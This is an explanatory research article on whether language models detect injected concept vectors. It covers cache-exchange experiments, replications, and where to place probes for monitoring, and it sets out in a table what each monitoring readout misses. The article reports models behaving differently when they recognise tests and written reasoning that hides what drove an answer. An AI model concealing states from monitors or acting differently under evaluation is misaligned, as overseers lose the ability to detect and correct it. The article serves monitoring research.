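This is in effect a cache exchange in which the donor is the same model, steered while it reads the same text. Because the text is identical with and without the injection, any difference in the answer must come from the cache.

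With a plain prompt, the difference was tiny. It became large when the first message included a document that summarized janus's argument and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. These are averages over nine concepts:

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With the document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The rise from 0.3% to 39.9% came with an increase in false positives of only 0.6 percentage points. Results from the other prompts don't support the conclusion that the model needed an explanation of how it could look into its cache. When the model was falsely told that its weights had been fine-tuned, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when it was given the true description and the same document. (Accuracy here is the average of the success rates with and without injection, so guessing gives 50%.) A vague question about whether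 some concept seemed particularly salient worked equally well when meaningless filler text replaced the document.

The logit lens shows a much stronger signal than the answers do. "Yes" begins to appear around layer 48, well above the injected layers. The gap between runs with and without injection is widest around layers 58 to 62, where "yes" comes close to 100% under some prompts when there is an injection. The signal drops sharply in the last two or three layers. An earlier blog post, vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, found that "yes" also rose somewhat in the upper layers without any injection, so one has to look at the gap rather than the height of the curve.

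Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know what causes the drop. Training may have taught the model to deny having inner states, or such denials may be the most likely continuation of the text. They cite work by Macar and others on Gemma 3 27B that favors the first explanation. In that model, removing directions associated with refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model also lacked this detection ability before post-training.

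To test whether the cache preserves the concept itself, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They read its choice at layer 62 with the logit lens. If the model always chose correctly, its choices would convey $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits about the concept. They conveyed 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 with it, and up to 1.66 with other prompts.

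The model identified some concepts much better than others. With the document, it put 99.7% of its probability on "programming" when that was the injected concept, but it also put an average of 43% on "programming" across all nine concepts. It almost never identified cats or bread. Still, the readout is a digit whose meaning changes with every shuffle, so a general tendency to mention the injected concept can't explain the successes.

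Two larger models also showed signs of detection, but the prompts affected them differently. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was 75% without the document and 38% with it, because the document led the model to answer "yes" 97% of the time even without an injection.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is unusual without access to what it is. They repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%, with no false positives in a few dozen control runs. But neither model named the right concept in more than about 14% of cases at any layer.

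The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. In Qwen, 75% of them were "apple". Wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into the answer, while at one of the layers tested the correct word took about 43. One would expect this if the model first detects a disturbance and the injected vector then gradually pushes it toward talking about the concept.

In another test on Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so it could affect the answer only through the cache. The detection rate hardly changed. But when they injected the vector in the upper half of the model, the answers mentioned the concept much less often.

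Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept, as a limit on their own results, that information about a concept can persist in the cache without the model recognizing it as injected. In their experiments, yes-or-no detection was at chance under the prompts where the cache revealed the most about the concept. Persistence is still useful for monitoring a model, because a decoder can find the information, but it isn't enough for someone who relies on the model's answer.

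### Is "yes" a detection at all?

Injecting a vector might also just make the model less certain of its answers. The post *Introspection or entropy?* tests this on 14 open models. It measures the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits, both for the question about injected thoughts and for factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, injection moved both gaps by the same amount, though individual models varied widely in both directions. Across questions, the best predictor of the shift was how strongly the model had favored "no" before injection, as if injection pushed every gap toward zero.

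When the post's author also injected "masquerades" while asking about "oceans", the models were no less likely to answer "yes" than when the two words matched. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection doesn't depend on content.

Measuring scores matters because probabilities can hide a shift. If the gap (the score for "yes" minus the score for "no") goes from −8 to −6, the probability of "yes" rises only from 0.03% to 0.25%. If it goes from −1 to +1, the probability rises from 27% to 73%. A factual question that the model answers with great confidence may therefore seem unaffected even though its gap has moved as far as that of a question the model is unsure about.

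In a reply posted under *Introspection or entropy?*, Pearson-Vogel's side objects that those tests left the vector in place while the model answered. This adds noise to the answer and makes the concept's name more likely, regardless of what the model has noticed. Pearson-Vogel's team removed the vector before asking, which avoids the naming problem, but a disturbed cache could still make a model less confident in answering "no".

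The figures in vgel's post allow a rough check. They come from the same Qwen model, with the vector for "cat" injected only into earlier context. Converted into the gap between "yes" and "no", they give:

| Question | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought, no document | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.2 |
| Injected thought, with the document | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
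| Factual questions, with the document | 0.001% | 0.005% | about 1.6 |

If injection only pushed gaps toward zero, the factual questions should have moved most, since the model was most confident about them. With the document, they moved about a third as far as the question about injected thoughts, so a push toward zero doesn't explain that result, at least for this vector. The last row averages over many questions and uses heavily rounded figures, so its shift could be from about 1 to 2.4. Without the document, the question about injected thoughts shifts no more than the factual questions do, so that shift is poor evidence that the model detects anything.

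Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random noise of equal length. Across 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. A bigger problem is that injection also changed the answers to questions that invite mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids. It moved these answers by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it moved them more than the answers about injected thoughts.

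Lederman and Mahowald found something similar. At one setting, Qwen detected injections well. But it also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection.

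### Pointing to the disturbed sentence

A question that can't be answered "yes" or "no" avoids much of this trouble. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) first showed that yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B is an artifact. Strong injections at the lowest layer seemed to give 97% accuracy, but they shifted the answers to factual questions by almost exactly as much as the answers about detection. Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

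They then showed the same model ten sentences, injected a vector at the positions of one, and asked which sentence had received it. A general shift toward answering "yes" doesn't help the model choose between sentences. The model picked the right one up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy.

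Since the injection affected only the positions of one sentence, attention must have carried the information to the answer. Both abilities depended on injecting at the lowest layers and dropped to chance at much higher ones. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to having too few layers left to combine the signal, and to later layers dampening the disturbance.

Another reading is that a vector added at layer 2 has nearly the same effect as a strange word in the text, so the model may be reporting odd input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Singh and others that supports this. In that study, models that detected injections couldn't reliably tell them apart from matched changes to the input.

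### The failed replication

Lindsey's strict criterion requires a coherent answer that reports an injection at once and names the concept correctly. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* applied it and found no successes in 400 trials with injections and no false positives in 80 control trials. With weak injections, the model wrote normally and didn't mention the concept. With strong ones, it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. The author suspects, without much confidence, that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training and isn't a general property of large models.

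Lederman and Mahowald got positive results from the same model, and the choice of layer probably explains the difference. The replication injected at layer 84 of 126, and also checked layers 70, 90 and 100, because Lindsey had found the best layer about two thirds of the way up. Lederman and Mahowald's detection rate for Llama was highest at layer 30. At layer 70 it was 4.3%, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept in 0.7% of coherent answers. The replication's zero successes in 400 trials are compatible with rates that low.

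The replication also tested only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and used weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory. It is good evidence that the best layer for Claude doesn't carry over to Llama, but it provides little evidence about how Llama would respond to injections at lower layers.

### How much a self-report is worth

Suppose someone uses Qwen2.5-Coder with the long document as an alarm, and one conversation in 1,000 contains an injected concept. At its measured rates, the model would flag about 40 of the 100 conversations with an injection in every 100,000, along with about 800 of the other 99,900. Only about one alarm in 21 would be correct. Llama 3.3 70B is useless as an alarm with the same document because it answers "yes" almost every time. Anyone using this method would have to measure both rates again for every model and every prompt.

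A "no" is worth even less, since the signal can be strong at layer 60 and vanish before the output.

These estimates are for injected vectors, which are the easy case because the experimenter picks a strong and unusual disturbance. An undesirable state that arises during ordinary use may not stand out from the context. In a side experiment closer to that situation, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with emergent misalignment process the first part of the conversation, then let the original model continue from that version's cache. The probability that the model reported an injection rose by only 0.8 percentage points on average, while the answers to ambiguous control questions moved by 11.9.

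The earlier blog post presented this as successful introspection, but the later paper doesn't count it as detection. Loos and Eberle found that, in smaller Qwen models, a misaligned model's cache can make the base model give misaligned answers. A cache may therefore change a model's behavior without the model being able to report that anything is wrong.

### Where to place a probe

A probe doesn't depend on whether the model will answer a question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite 2023 work by Burns and others, in which probing a model's activations gave correct answers more often than asking the model did. But whoever installs a probe has to choose which positions and layers to read.

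Take a linear probe that gives each position a score, $s_j = x_j^l \cdot w + b$, for some unwanted state. A monitor can use the score at the last position alone, or pool the scores of all $n$ positions by taking their mean or their maximum:

$$s_n \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad\qquad \max_j s_j$$

Suppose a text has 200 positions, and that without the unwanted state the scores are random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what each method would report, with the typical size of random variation:

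| Where the signal is | Last position | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 0.07 | 2.7 ± 0.4 |
| 6 at one earlier position | 0 ± 1 | 0.03 ± 0.07 | about 6 |
| 6 at the last position | 6 ± 1 | 0.03 ± 0.07 | about 6 |
| 0.3 at every position | 0.3 ± 1 | 0.3 ± 0.07 | 3.0 ± 0.4 |

The last position misses a signal that sits at one earlier token. The mean dilutes it until it disappears in the noise. The maximum finds it, but misses a weak signal spread over the whole text, which the mean detects easily. The maximum also becomes less reliable as texts get longer. With 20,000 positions, noise alone produces a maximum of about 4, so the threshold for an alarm has to rise. (Real scores at neighboring positions aren't independent, which makes the mean noisier than the table suggests.)

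The exchange and patching experiments give some idea of which row to expect, although they measure effects on the output, not probe accuracy. A probe at the last prompt token suits the conventions and dispositions that Loos and Eberle studied, which often depended most on that token. For Li's order prompts, the maximum suits the Qwen and Llama models, where a few tokens held most of the decision, and the mean suits the two families where the decision was more spread out. In the stories about Bob and Carla, a probe at the last position would detect the drink only in the upper layers.

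A monitor can score each new position as the model generates it. This takes little extra computation and covers the whole answer, but not the prompt unless the monitor scores that too.

The last layer is a poor place for a probe, even though it is closest to the output. The signal fades there in Pearson-Vogel's experiment, and Lindsey found the same with states he hadn't injected. When he told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while it copied an unrelated sentence, its residual vectors contained a clear component for "aquariums" about two thirds of the way up, but in the last layer that component was no stronger than usual.

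### What each readout misses

A monitor can also read the text, the attention maps or the entire cache. Each has its own blind spot:

| Readout | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Everything the model has passed on through tokens | Results that stay in the residual stream and the cache |
| Attention maps | Which positions a head reads from | What it reads there, and anything that recurrent layers carry |
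| Vector at the last position | What the model has gathered there by that layer | Facts that remain at earlier positions until a later layer or token needs them |
| Whole cache | Everything that later positions can read through attention | Which entries they will use, and the prediction the model has just made |

The whole cache is the most complete of these, but a monitor needs a decoder to extract any information from it. In a hybrid model, the monitor also needs the recurrent layers' matrices and short histories.

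In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This is most informative when the task forces the model to write. By the access rule, a long calculation whose steps can't run in parallel has to leave some trace in the text, but a short one needn't. For example, when DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers over a row of dots, a reader of the text would have seen only dots.

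A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which something in the prompt biased the models' predictions, but their written explanations gave other reasons. Harmless reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model computed nothing else, though a harmful plan in the reasoning is still good grounds for an alarm. A probe can detect some of what the reasoning omits, especially results the model needs for only a few layers and never has to write down.

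### Interventions that a model may notice

Monitoring sometimes involves changing a model's internal state as well as reading it. Some models recognize when someone is testing them and may behave differently. One proposed remedy is to steer the model's activations during a test so that it treats the situation as real. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn testers not to assume that the model fails to notice the steering. Their model almost always denied an injection in response to a plain prompt, so a tester who relied on its answers could easily have missed the signal in the layers below.

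Training can make models much better at detecting steering. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues describe work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models for this task. The best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts that hadn't appeared in its training, and named 71.2% of them correctly. But the trained models also became easier to steer, so detecting an intervention didn't help them resist it.
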